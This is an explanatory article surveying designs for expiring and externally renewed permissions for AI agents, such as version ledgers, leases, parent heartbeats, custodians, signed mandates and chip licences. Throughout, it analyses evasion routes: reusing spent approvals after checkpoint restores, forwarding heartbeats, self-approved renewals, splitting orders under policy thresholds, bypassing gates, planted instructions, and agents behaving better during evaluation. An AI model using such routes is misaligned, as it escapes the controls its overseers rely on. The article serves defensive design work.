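A slot is harder to divide than money. With one production slot, only one of the new versions can place orders, while the other might compare prices. For both to place orders at once, the manager would need to grant two slots. The prototype is stricter and never lets two active versions have permission for the same type of action, so one might buy toner and the other paper.

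Retiring a version doesn't invalidate its successors, but revoking it does. Each version's entry lists the identifiers of all its ancestors, and revocation permanently voids one of these identifiers. If the manager revokes version 1, the gate rejects new actions by all of that version's descendants. A copy that was offline at the time doesn't need to be notified, because the gate will reject its next order.

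### Rollback and independent re-rooting

Version 2 chooses bad suppliers, so at 14:00 the company restores the code of version 1. The restored program may be identical to the one that ran at 09:00, but the ledger registers it as version 3, a successor of version 2. It needs a new certification and gets only what version 2 has left. If version 2 has spent 50 of its 70 units, version 3 gets at most 20, not the 100 that the same code held at 09:00.

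New authority can enter only through what Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root. A party outside the agent's control issues a new grant. The ledger checks that no version is still active and that a certifier under independent control has approved the program, then starts a new line with no parent. Deleting the old parent's name from an entry doesn't count as a re-root, and earlier revocations remain in force.

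Spending under the new grant starts from zero, so the manager can let the agent spend another 100 units. A separate, permanent ceiling limits how much budget the active versions may hold at once. It doesn't limit total spending across successive grants, which depends on whoever issues them.

Of these operations, only re-rooting renews a permission, because it requires someone outside the agent to decide to supply more authority. Replacement, fork and rollback pass on the authority that is left. But the grants in Zhu and Wang's model consist of actions, budgets and slots, and have no end time. A company that wants its agent to stop at 17:00 would have to add an end time and make every successor inherit it, much as a sub-agent's permission should end no later than its parent's.

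### How far the tests support the protocol

Zhu and Wang wrote down 32 cases with the correct decision for each, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse. Twenty-four of them combine six kinds of change, such as a new model or memory policy, with four outcomes: a harmless rewrite, a narrower permission, a wider one, and an attempt to weaken the controls. The other eight cover replacement, forks, revocation, rollback and similar events. They ran every case through two command formats, direct calls and a message queue, and all 64 decisions matched the correct ones.

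A separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 runs. It rejected all 28 records in which the researchers had altered an important fact and recalculated the surrounding checksums to hide the change. In another test, the researchers stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a handoff to disk. The program recovered correctly each time, to the state before the handoff in 12 cases and to the state after it in four.

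The researchers also compared simpler rules on the same 32 cases. Checking each version separately against the original limits gave the right answer in 29. The three errors included the copied grant, and the rule scored high mostly because few of the cases test for this problem. Requiring new approval after any change gave the right answer in 18, because it refused all 14 harmless changes. These rules were the researchers' own simplified versions, not existing products.

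These results show that the prototype follows its rules in cases its designers chose. The two command formats use the same ledger, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rules themselves are right. The crash test covers one way of saving files on one machine and doesn't show what happens when several machines share a ledger.

Zhu and Wang also tried the ledger with software from two public projects. In each, the gate accepted an action from the new version and rejected the same action from the old one. For one of the projects, the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made one scripted edit with the project's editing tool and didn't run its full self-improvement process.

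The prototype doesn't authenticate callers, so a real system would need a way to stop one version from posing as another. If an unregistered copy used its original's identity, the two would share one budget, but the ledger would record the two running programs as one.

The proofs also depend on assumptions, the most important being that every protected action passes through the gate. If the purchasing agent has the number of a company credit card, it can bypass the gate by ordering from a supplier's website, and the ledger won't record the purchase.

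### Restored checkpoints and spent approvals

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are records of an agent's state that it can return to after an error. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent's memory to an earlier state without reversing changes in the outside world. An approval that the agent has already used can then reappear in its memory as unused.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee could reuse an approval by restoring an agent to an earlier state. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to its state between the approval and the deletion, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The restored agent has the token but no record of using it. A service that checks only the token's signature will accept it again.

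In the researchers' tests with simulated services, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service checked only the signature, and all attempts failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows directly from what each service checks.

Payments can repeat in a similar way. Banks often recognise a repeated request by its reference number, which works if the program resends the same request. After a restore, a language model may write a slightly different request with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In trials by Zheng and colleagues, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

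The list of used tokens has to survive the restore as well. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored the database from a snapshot. If the purchasing company restores its issuer from last night's backup, permissions it revoked this morning may work again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that recovery can restore a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll an agent back. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming that the ledger never returns to an earlier state.

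A restored agent can also apply an old approval to the wrong target. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox and then switch to a real mailbox to inspect it. When they restored the agent to the earlier step, the mail service stayed on the real mailbox, so the agent repeated the approved action there and forwarded real mail.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,735 tasks across five agent frameworks and restored a checkpoint from each. In 2.3% of the tasks, the restored agent had lost the record of something it had done in the outside world. Few tasks involved actions with lasting outside effects, so the figure would probably be higher for an agent that makes purchases all day.

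Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't solve this. The researchers built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and they forced a failure between each action and its record. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, 90 workflows went wrong, since the agent could repeat something it had already done. When it recorded the action first, 93 went wrong, since it could skip something it had never done. The results show that the outside service has to help, for instance by recognising a repeated request. The numbers don't measure how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers caused every one.

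Zheng and colleagues propose placing a component between the agent and its tools to log every action that can't be undone. In their design, a language model compares each new request with the log after a restore. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the component returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If the meaning differs, it blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work. If the request reuses a spent approval, the component warns the agent before the attempt. A warning doesn't stop a determined user, so the service still needs its own list of used tokens. Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented the design, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be fooled.

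A checkpoint can also produce several agents at once. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated environments, lets developers start any number of copies from one snapshot, each with the same contents in memory. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what happens when several processes resume the same run after it has paused for a person's approval. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so approving one payment could produce as many payments as there were processes. Khan's remedy requires each process to claim the approval in a shared store before acting, and only one claim can succeed.

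## Designs in which an outside party must renew

If a permission expires quickly unless someone outside the agents acts, an old one is much less useful to copies, restored versions and sub-agents. Depending on the design, the outside party may approve one more period, authorise a new task, send a regular signal, or carry out the action itself with a key that the agent never holds.

### Leases with a sealed end

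*ERC-8370*, a draft standard from 2026, covers agents that hold money on Ethereum-family blockchains and create further agents to work for them. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It can run programs, called smart contracts, that release money only under set conditions. Each agent has a mandate that sets its spending cap, its expiry, whom it may pay and how many generations of agents it may produce. A child's mandate cannot be wider than its parent's. A guardian, whose key lies outside the agent's code, can freeze an agent and all its descendants.

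The *ERC-8370* draft also provides for a lease that the guardian has to renew, but its author hesitated to build it. Everything else in the contract can only tighten permissions. A child can only narrow its mandate, the generation counter only counts down, and an expiry never moves later. A renew function would be the first to loosen permissions, so the rule against loosening them would need a permanent exception for the guardian.

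The author's proposed way out is to fix three values when the agent comes into existence: the length of a period, the number of periods and the absolute end. None of them can change afterwards. Renewal works like this:

1. Near the end of a period, the guardian sends the contract a signed approval.
2. The contract moves the current expiry forward by exactly one period, but never past the absolute end.
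3. When the agent tries to make a payment, the gate compares the current expiry with the time.

If the guardian sends nothing, payments fail when the period ends. The guardian can only approve or refuse the next period and can't choose a date. The author chose this limit because a guardian who sets dates may start to reward good performance with more time. An agent that needs longer than its absolute end would have to be replaced by a new agent with a fresh grant, similar to an independent re-root in Zhu and Wang's protocol.

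The author argues that renewal under this scheme relaxes nothing, because it only uses time that the mandate granted at the start. This is true of the final expiry. Anyone who inspects a 30-day mandate on the first day must already allow for a guardian who approves every renewal, so no renewal makes that worst case worse. But renewal does relax the current expiry, since the gate will then accept a payment that it would otherwise have refused. A sealed lease under a 30-day mandate is therefore never looser than an ordinary 30-day permission, but it is looser than a one-day permission that nobody can renew.

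The description of the sealed lease doesn't limit how early the guardian may approve a period. A guardian who could send 29 approvals on the first day would turn 30 daily decisions into one. To prevent this, the contract should accept an approval only near the end of the current period.

### A parent and a child with different renewal times

Suppose a parent agent starts at midnight on day 0 with 30 periods of 24 hours, which makes midnight on day 30 its absolute end. It creates a child at midnight on day 10. The child's periods can last at most 24 hours, it can have at most 30 of them, and it must end by midnight on day 30, because none of these three values may exceed the parent's. The child therefore has time for only 20 periods of 24 hours. If the contract compared only the number of periods, the child could have 30 periods of 24 hours and run until day 40.

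Limiting the number of periods has the side effect that the child must end sooner if the guardian checks on it more often. With checks every 12 hours, the child would need 40 periods to reach day 30. It can have only 30, so it has to end on day 25, five days early. Comparing only the period length and the absolute end would avoid this.

A fixed end date also has an advantage over a budget. The author found that a contract which deducts a child's budget from its parent's can still let the total grow with each generation, because each child's count of what it has handed out starts at zero. With a cap of 100 at the root, three generations could together hold 300. An end date doesn't grow this way, so if it is set at day 30, even a tenth-generation descendant has to stop by then.

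The author suspected that parents and children whose periods end at different times would cause trouble. Suppose the parent instead creates the child at noon on day 10. The child's periods run from noon to noon, and it gets 19 of them, since a 20th would pass the parent's end. At noon on day 14, the guardian renews the child until noon on day 15. At the following midnight, the guardian refuses to renew the parent, which stops, but the child has another 12 hours. If the guardian's software goes on approving the child separately, the child can work until noon on day 29 without either agent exceeding its absolute end.

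The contract already running wouldn't catch this. *ERC-8370* compares a child's expiry, cap and payees with its parent's once, when the child is created, and afterwards checks the child's ancestors only for a freeze. That is enough for values that never change, but a renewable expiry changes, so the gate would have to check at every payment that each ancestor's lease is current.

The alternative is to end each of the child's periods no later than the parent's current expiry, as the end-time rule for delegation requires. This conflicts with fixed-length periods. At noon on day 14, the parent's permission lasts only until midnight, so the contract would have to give the child either a 12-hour period or none.

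### What the running contract shows

Nobody has tried the sealed lease. The contract stores a flag marking an agent as needing a lease and passes the flag on to the agent's children, but it has no renew function and never reads the flag while running.

The author has built a related gate on a test network. It lets a payment through only with a signed verdict from an issuer on a list that the guardian controls. In one test, the agent signed its own verdict. The signature was valid, but the gate rejected the payment because the agent wasn't on the list. A renewal contract would need the same check, or the agent could approve its own next period.

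A later version of the gate accepted a second type of signature, but the author found a serious bug in how the gate handled it. The gate verified the signature but did not check whether the signed verdict approved or rejected the payment, so a signed rejection would have released the money. After fixing the bug, the author tested two signed verdicts on the same payment that differed only in the decision, and the rejection blocked the payment.

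Anyone who steals the guardian's key gains total control, so the author recommends requiring several key holders to act together, although the first test gate relied on a single key. The contract also has no force outside the networks that recognise it. An agent that can write its own code and pay its own costs could reproduce on another blockchain, and the author concedes that the mandate does not prevent this.

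### Credentials that end with the task

A lease by the day suits an agent with a standing job. For an agent that has one thing to do, the task itself can set the end. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network company Cloudflare published in 2026, applies this to a finance team's nightly agent, which compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a short summary:

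1. A scheduler starts the task. An access engine takes the template that somebody approved for this kind of task and narrows it to what the person behind the task and the agent service may do. The result is a ceiling that lasts ten minutes and covers the report, the two ledgers, a support operation and one form of output.
2. An identity broker issues a credential that expires no later than the task ends. It works only together with a key in the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The model never receives that key.
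3. The agent requests the report, which the policy classes as protected. The harness holds it back until every point of enforcement has confirmed that the agent can no longer reach the processor or use the support operation.
4. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses.

The agent had the support permission when the task began and lost it by reading the report. Silverlock calls this one-way mechanism the Trust Ratchet. Renewing the credential can't bring the permission back, because each renewal checks both the original ceiling and everything the task has lost since. Renewal also can't extend the task's maximum lifetime, and even a person can't restore a permission to a running task.

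Authority that a task has lost can be restored only by authorising a new task. An agent might try to exploit this by passing the protected report to a new task that can still use the support operation. Silverlock's rules prevent this by keeping the data's classification when it passes between tasks, so the new task is also restricted from the start unless someone with the authority to lower the classification does so.

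A missing message has the same effect as a refusal. If any enforcement point fails to confirm the new restrictions, the harness doesn't release the report. The task ends early if nobody renews the credential, and it ends after ten minutes even if someone does.

Most of the human judgement goes into the template, which is also the weakest part of the design as a form of outside renewal. A nightly task can run 365 times a year on one approval. Its ten-minute credentials don't help if the company switches processors and forgets the job. Silverlock describes a review that proposes withdrawing permissions that successful runs don't use, but this wouldn't catch a forgotten job, which uses its permissions every night. The template itself needs to expire unless its owner renews it.

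The power to start tasks needs the same protection as the power to renew. If the finance agent could trigger the scheduler, it could get another ten minutes at any time. Silverlock's guarantees also assume that no traffic bypasses the harness and the network controls, and that the shared control system refuses requests when it fails. The design is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no tests of it.

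The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a looser arrangement for long tasks. Tokens last five minutes by default, and the agent renews them itself with the same scope or a narrower one, up to a limit on the number of renewals. With a limit of eleven renewals, the agent could work for an hour. The limit caps how long the task can run, but the agent renews its own permission until then unless the issuer also checks whether the task should continue.

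### Heartbeats from a parent to its children

An operator may need to stop an agent within seconds, which neither a daily lease nor a ten-minute task allows. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) addresses sub-agents that outlive their parent. In the paper's example, an operator shuts down a coding agent that has begun to write insecure code, but its 50 sub-agents can keep publishing that code until their one-hour tokens expire.

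In Deochake's protocol, a child can act only while its parent keeps sending heartbeats. The parent has a separate pair of keys for this purpose. When it creates a child, it puts a fingerprint into the child's credential:

binding = H(parent's public heartbeat key ‖ child's identifier)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means that one item follows the other. The fingerprint prevents the child from using some other parent's heartbeats. The parent then divides time into intervals of Δ seconds. In each interval it signs the interval's number, n = ⌊t/Δ⌋, and sends the signed number to its children. The brackets mean rounding down. When a child wants to place an order, three things happen:

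1. The gate sends the child a random number.
2. The child signs the random number together with the latest heartbeat, and returns both with its credential.
3. The gate checks the two signatures and the fingerprint, and then checks that the heartbeat is recent.

The gate needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it stored beforehand. It doesn't contact the issuer, and nobody has to send a revocation. Once the parent stops sending heartbeats, its last one becomes too old and every gate begins to refuse the parent's children.

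Deochake's design also lets the parent cut off one child by not sending it heartbeats, but this works only if the other children don't pass theirs on. All the children receive the same signed number, so a sibling can give its copy to the excluded child, and the gate will accept it. One of the design's delivery methods even has agents forward heartbeats to one another. Heartbeats that name a particular child would solve this, but the parent would have to sign one for each child in every interval.

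### How long a cut-off child survives

Let W be the greatest age that the gate allows. The gate accepts a heartbeat as long as

n_now − n_heartbeat ≤ W/Δ

With Deochake's recommended settings, Δ is 10 seconds and W is 30, so a heartbeat can be up to three intervals old. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and stops immediately afterwards. The gate accepts that heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, which means until 12:00:40. If the gate's clock is a second slow, the child gets until 12:00:41. In general, a child survives its parent by at most

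W + Δ + ε

where ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gate's. The extra Δ arises because the gate counts whole intervals. If the parent stops at 12:00:09 instead, its last heartbeat still dates from 12:00:00, and the child has only 31 seconds left.

Network delay doesn't let a cut-off child run longer, because the gate counts from the interval the parent signed, not from when the heartbeat arrives. A heartbeat that takes 12 seconds to reach the child is valid for 28 more seconds instead of 40, so a slow network can stop children that should continue. If the gate counted from arrival, a slow network would keep a cut-off child running, and the child could hold back a heartbeat and present it later.

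A fast clock at the gate makes heartbeats look older than they are and ends the permission early, while a slow one makes them look younger. An agent that could set the gate's clock back could keep using an old heartbeat, so the bound holds only if the agents can't change that clock.

In Deochake's test of these settings, a child survived for 39.2 seconds, against a limit of 40. Further tests used agents running on the language model GPT-4o-mini, with a limit of 20 seconds. After Deochake killed their parent, five workers with one-hour tokens made another 175 tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for most of the hour. With heartbeats, the workers made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a family of 49 agents on four levels, all 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds. One worker was told to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but all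 ten of its attempts failed.

Only Deochake has tested the protocol. The 90-fold improvement claimed in the paper compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token lifetime. Against the purchasing agent's 15-minute tokens, the improvement would be about 22-fold. Even 40 seconds can allow a lot of damage, since it is enough time for about 160 tool calls at the rate of those five workers.

### Who keeps the heartbeat going

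Lost messages could stop a healthy group of agents, so Deochake simulated 100 child agents on an unreliable network. When a tenth of heartbeats were lost, the gates wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, because a child has to miss several heartbeats in a row before it loses access. The parent could reduce that rate to 0.01% by handing out the next three heartbeats in advance.

Heartbeats issued in advance still work after the parent has stopped. Three of them add 30 seconds, raising the limit from 40 seconds to 70. If the parent issues an hour's worth before a planned disconnection, its children can keep running for an hour after it stops. Deochake points out that replacing the heartbeat key would cancel the heartbeats already issued. But every gate would then have to receive a message, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

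A thief who copies the heartbeat key can keep the children running until every gate has received a new key. Deochake therefore keeps the key in secure hardware, where it can't be copied. However, a compromised parent that is still running can continue to get signatures from the hardware.

Using the protocol with OAuth creates another risk. Deochake suggests tokens that last about 24 hours, since the heartbeats provide the real limit. A gate that checks only the token would accept it until it expired, even if the heartbeats had stopped.

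The greatest difficulty is that the parent is also an agent. If the purchasing agent sends the heartbeats for its price checker, it decides every ten seconds whether the price checker continues. The protocol doesn't detect a misbehaving parent. Deochake assumes that some outside monitor will notice one and shut it down. The purchasing agent has to get its own heartbeats from somewhere else, such as a company server it can't administer.

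*Lease-CAP*, a draft from Sirraya Labs, a small laboratory, describes a credential that states what its holder may do but contains no dates. The issuer signs a separate message with the time of the latest contact, and gates check the lease against only the most recent valid message.

Even when a server sends the heartbeat, the signal should have its own expiry time. A server that sends a signal every ten seconds until somebody tells it to stop will continue by default, which is the problem that expiry was supposed to solve. If the manager's approval lasts until 17:00, the server should stop at 17:00 unless she approves again. Under this lease, somebody must decide whether to renew, and the heartbeat allows an early refusal to take effect within seconds, even at a gate that no message can reach.

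### What an agent's own heartbeat shows

In many computer systems, heartbeats travel the other way. Each program that uses Chubby or ZooKeeper, two services that help groups of servers coordinate, must send the service regular messages. If the messages stop, the service treats the program as crashed and releases whatever the program had reserved. Gray and Cheriton's file caches work much the same way.

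If the purchasing agent sends its own heartbeat, the heartbeat shows only that the agent, or something with its key, is running. An agent that has started to order from a fraudulent supplier will still send its heartbeat on time. Deochake contrasts an ordinary lease, which lets a server detect that its client has failed, with a heartbeat from the parent, which lets the gate detect that the parent has stopped vouching for the child. An agent's own heartbeat is still useful for cleaning up after crashes, but if a permission depends only on that heartbeat, the agent can renew its own permission.

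### Custodians that act for the agent

An agent can also work without holding a credential for the service it uses. Instead, an outside service called a custodian holds the credential and acts on the agent's behalf. For example, the purchasing agent asks the custodian to order toner. The custodian checks the order against the manager's grant, uses the company's key to send it to the supplier, and returns the result. The custodian stops acting after 17:00, or as soon as the manager withdraws her grant, and the agent has no leftover token it could keep using.

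*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a finished Ethereum standard, defines a wallet that carries out an agent's transaction only if a cryptographic proof shows that the transaction fits a policy set by the money's owner. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) does something comparable for OAuth by wrapping credentials so that agents never see the underlying tokens.

Custodians are especially useful with services that don't support expiry, because a custodian can stop using a fixed key at a set time, such as 17:00, even though the key may work for years. Such services are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

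The arrangement fails if the agent can reach the service another way, such as with a copy of the same key in an old settings file. Custody keeps the agent from renewing its own permissions, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else decides whether to renew them. If the owner's policy has no end date, the custodian will serve the agent indefinitely.

In the discussion of *ERC-8370*, the author and another participant preferred a gate to a custodian because custody requires a trusted holder. A gate also requires trust, but a broken gate lets agents act with credentials they already have, while a corrupt custodian can spend the company's money itself.

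### Mandates that a person signs

A valid credential shows that an agent may act, but it doesn't show whether a particular action is within what a human authorised earlier (Yossif 2026, *Problem Statement*, a draft submitted to the IETF). Ganesan's design tries to use passkeys to link the action to that authorisation. A passkey is a cryptographic key for one website, usually kept in secure hardware on a person's phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint or a code. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person must unlock the key each time.

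Ganesan therefore splits the work between a person and a program called the authenticator. The authenticator runs separately from the agent and keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The manager signs a mandate with her own passkey. It names the agent's key, the services and actions she permits, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry. A toner order then goes as follows:

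1. The ordering service sends a random challenge.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this service and this order, and that it hasn't expired.
3. If the order is of a kind that needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone. Her signature covers this one order and doesn't work for any other.
4. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key and adds a counter that rises with every signature.
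5. The service checks the signatures, the counter and the mandate's expiry, and issues a short-lived token.

The service revokes a key if its counter fails to rise, because somebody may have cloned the key. The agent can't choose which service a signature is for, because the software that manages the agent's connections supplies the service's address.

If the manager doesn't answer her phone, that order doesn't go through. If she lets the mandate expire, the authenticator stops signing, and the service would refuse the request anyway. Ganesan describes no procedure for renewal, so she would presumably have to sign a new mandate to continue. Signing would be a deliberate act, and harder to fake than a click on an emailed link, because the agent can't put her finger on the phone.

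How often she has to decide depends on the expiry she chose. For agents in the cloud, Ganesan limits each credential to one task. On a developer's own computer, a credential can last as long as the mandate, and a ten-year mandate would pass every check. The service has to make sure its short-lived token doesn't outlast the mandate.

The hardware keeps anyone from copying the agent's key but can't always identify the source of a signature request. On most desktop systems, the authenticator identifies the requesting program in software, and somebody with administrator rights can defeat that check. A planted instruction can also lead the agent to misuse a service that the mandate permits. Ganesan's authenticator sends a signed heartbeat to reveal when somebody has interrupted it, but the heartbeat doesn't renew anything. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and the security analysis is informal.

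### Licences for AI chips

A lease can also cover the machine that an agent runs on. *ERC-8269* proposes a signed, expiring lease that links an agent's identity to a particular piece of hardware or runtime environment, so the identity can move between machines.

Proposals for licences on AI chips would require outside renewal for the operator's hardware, whatever software runs on it. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops when its licence runs out, unless the operator has loaded a new one. An outside licensor, such as the manufacturer or a government agency, signs each licence for one specific chip. The chip checks the signature itself, so the operator can load the licence by hand without a network connection. The licence can permit a set amount of computation instead of a length of time, because the operator might tamper with a clock.

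These proposals are usually meant to enforce export controls, and they restrict the company that owns the chip. Using the licence to stop a single agent, such as the purchasing agent, would also stop the payroll program on the same chip. The licence also can't stop an agent that moves to hardware without such a lock. And because the operator has the chip, it has more opportunity to tamper with the lock than an agent has to tamper with a gate on somebody else's server.

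### The designs against the two conditions

The last two columns of the table take the two conditions of outside renewal in turn.

| Design | Who decides | Does the permission lapse without a decision? | Can the agent make or avoid the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed lease (*ERC-8370*) | The guardian, once per period | Yes, if the guardian can't approve many periods in advance | Not if the guardian's key is safe and the gate also checks the ancestors' leases |
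| Task-bound credential (Silverlock) | The owner of the template, and whoever can start a task | Yes for each task, but the template needs its own end date | Not if the agent can't start tasks or bypass the harness |
| Parent's heartbeat (Deochake) | The parent agent, and whoever can stop it | Yes for the children, within W + Δ + ε if the parent issues no heartbeats in advance | A child can't forge a heartbeat, but a parent that holds the key can keep its children going |
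| Agent's own heartbeat | The agent | Only if the agent stops running | Yes |
| Custodian (Cronian and Johnson) | The owner who sets the policy | Only if the policy has an end date | Not if the agent has no other credential for the service |
| Signed mandate (Ganesan) | The person with the passkey | Yes, at the expiry she chose, however distant | Not unless it gains administrator rights over the authenticator's machine |
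| Chip licence | The licensor | Yes, for everything on the chip | Not on that chip, unless the operator or a thief defeats the lock |

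## Who decides on renewal, and on what evidence

Suppose a renewal service runs on a machine that the purchasing agent can't administer, but bases its decisions only on the agent's own reports. At 10:00 the agent reports four successful orders worth 60 units, and the service renews the permission until 10:15.

One of the four orders went to a supplier that doesn't exist. The agent counts an order as successful when the supplier's website accepts it, so a second service that read the same report would also approve the renewal. To catch the error, a service would need records that the agent can't edit, such as the warehouse's record of arrivals or the finance department's list of verified suppliers.

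### Counting approvers by who controls them

An approval counts for nothing if the agent controls the program that gives it, as with the "compliance reviewer" described earlier. If one employee runs three programs that each approve a renewal, their approvals count as one.

The theorem with which Zhu and Wang exclude self-certification makes this into a test. Let Ctl(x) be the control root that a protected list gives for principal x. When somebody proposes a changed version g of an agent, an approval from certifier c counts only if

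Ctl(c) ≠ Ctl(proposer of g)

The approval must also be authentic, name this exact version and its settings, and come from someone other than the version itself.

According to the theorem, records that a changed agent produces or controls can never be enough to make it active. Two of the premises matter most. The agent can't forge an approval that the system will accept as coming from another control root, and an alias, copy or descendant of the agent never counts as independent of it. The proof then goes as follows:

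1. A changed agent can become active in only two ways. Either it takes over from the version now running, or an outside party gives it a fresh grant after every version has stopped.
2. A takeover needs an approval that passes the test above, plus a decision by the ledger, which the agent can't modify.
3. A fresh grant needs an issuer and a certifier whose control roots both differ from the proposer's.
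4. The agent can't forge these approvals, relabel one of its own programs as independent or edit the list of control roots.
5. The agent's own records therefore never complete either route, so a party outside its control must have taken part.

The theorem covers approving changed versions, but an issuer can apply the same test at every renewal. The test compares each certifier with the agent's proposer. A company that wants two independent approvals also has to compare the certifiers with each other, because otherwise two accounts at one auditing firm would count as two auditors.

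The list of control roots is hard to get right. Zhu and Wang's method uses only declared control relations and doesn't detect hidden ones. An auditor that depends on the agent's owner for most of its income would still pass.

Even with a perfect list, independent evidence can be wrong. The theorem establishes where an approval came from, not whether the approver judged correctly. For example, an honest outside auditor who tests the purchasing agent against last year's price list still satisfies every condition of the theorem. Zhu and Wang's prototype stores a fingerprint of the evidence with the approval but never checks the evidence itself.

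### Evidence that stops applying

That auditor's test was probably sound when the price list was new. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes evidence that is no longer valid, for instance because it has expired, from evidence that is valid but no longer applies. A piece of evidence e can support a permission at time t only if

valid(e, t) and applicable(e, X_t)

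where X_t is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that time. Suppose a test in March shows that the purchasing agent orders correctly from domestic suppliers. In June the company adds foreign suppliers, who send invoices in other currencies. The March report is still genuine and hasn't expired, but it doesn't cover the new orders. A change in the agent can have the same effect. If the agent learns a new way of choosing suppliers, a test of the old way may say little about it.

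When something relevant changes, the system determines which evidence is still usable and then which claims it supports, such as "this agent handles orders reliably". A policy turns the supported claims into a permission, which cannot exceed a ceiling set by the principal. The policy can reduce one part of the permission and leave the rest unchanged. For example, the purchasing agent might keep its right to compare prices but need approval for foreign orders. If the company tests the agent on foreign invoices in July, the policy can restore the full permission.

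The paper tests this with a prototype trading agent and a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The market then moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. The model, tools and credentials stayed the same, and the evidence from the evaluation was still valid, but it didn't apply to the new conditions. The prototype cut the limit to $1,000 and withdrew live trading, so the agent could only propose simulated orders for a human to approve. When the market returned to conditions the evaluation had covered, the agent regained its permission.

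Each change to the permission also raises a version number. In one test, the agent presented an order approved under version 1 after the permission had moved to version 2, and the gate rejected the order before it reached the broker. In another, changing a dashboard's colour theme left the permission and its version number the same, and an earlier approval still worked.

A further test applied two policies to the same evidence, which no longer supported the claim that the agent could trade safely. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000 without human approval. Whoever writes the policy therefore decides how much missing evidence restricts the agent.

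One researcher designed the framework, the prototype and the scenarios, so the tests show only that the program follows its rules in a single simulated setting. They don't measure how often evidence goes stale in practice or whether anyone would notice. If no monitor reports a change, the permission stays in force, which is a good reason to keep an ordinary end time as well.

The paper acknowledges two further problems. An agent that can tell an evaluation from real work may behave better in the evaluation, so even genuine, current and applicable results can overstate its reliability. An attacker could also produce alarming evidence to shrink the agent's permissions until it can do very little. The paper suggests asking for corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous, but acting at once on proven tampering.

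### What a fixed policy can notice

A fixed policy can make the renewal decision, and it will reach the same decision from the same facts every time. A persuasive message from the agent has no effect unless a rule takes that message as input. Besides spending and suppliers, the policy can check whether the running version matches the approved one and whether the project's end date has passed. These checks depend on accurate records. If a project closes early and nobody enters the new end date, the policy will keep renewing the agent's permissions.

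A policy refuses renewal only for reasons somebody wrote down, so it may still grant renewal when toner orders have tripled while half the office works from home. The dashboard test shows the same limit. The prototype ignored the colour theme because nobody had declared that the permission depended on it, and it would also have ignored an important change if nobody had declared that dependency.

An agent can also learn what the rules don't cover. If the policy checks only orders above 50 units, the agent can place two orders of 30 without a check. A rule about daily totals closes that gap, but only if someone thinks to add it. Checking more often doesn't help, as the earlier calculation of overruns showed, because the policy repeats its mistakes at every renewal. A fixed policy suits the 31 routine renewals in a day, provided someone also reviews from time to time whether the company still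 needs the agent.

### What approval rates reveal about human reviewers

The obvious person to ask about renewal is the permission's human owner. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

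A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most requests are probably safe. In an invented example, 1% of requests should be refused. One reviewer catches all of these and mistakenly refuses 2% of the good requests. Another catches only 13.6% of the bad requests and refuses 2.9% of the good ones. Both approve 97.0% of all requests.

Anthropic compares the figure with how users respond to the plans Claude Code presents before a larger piece of work. Users reject 39% of these plans, which suggests that they look harder at them. But a user may reject a plan just because she wants the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

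Planting a bad request measures attention more directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people at their own jobs. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, one would expect fatigue to cause such a drop over a session.

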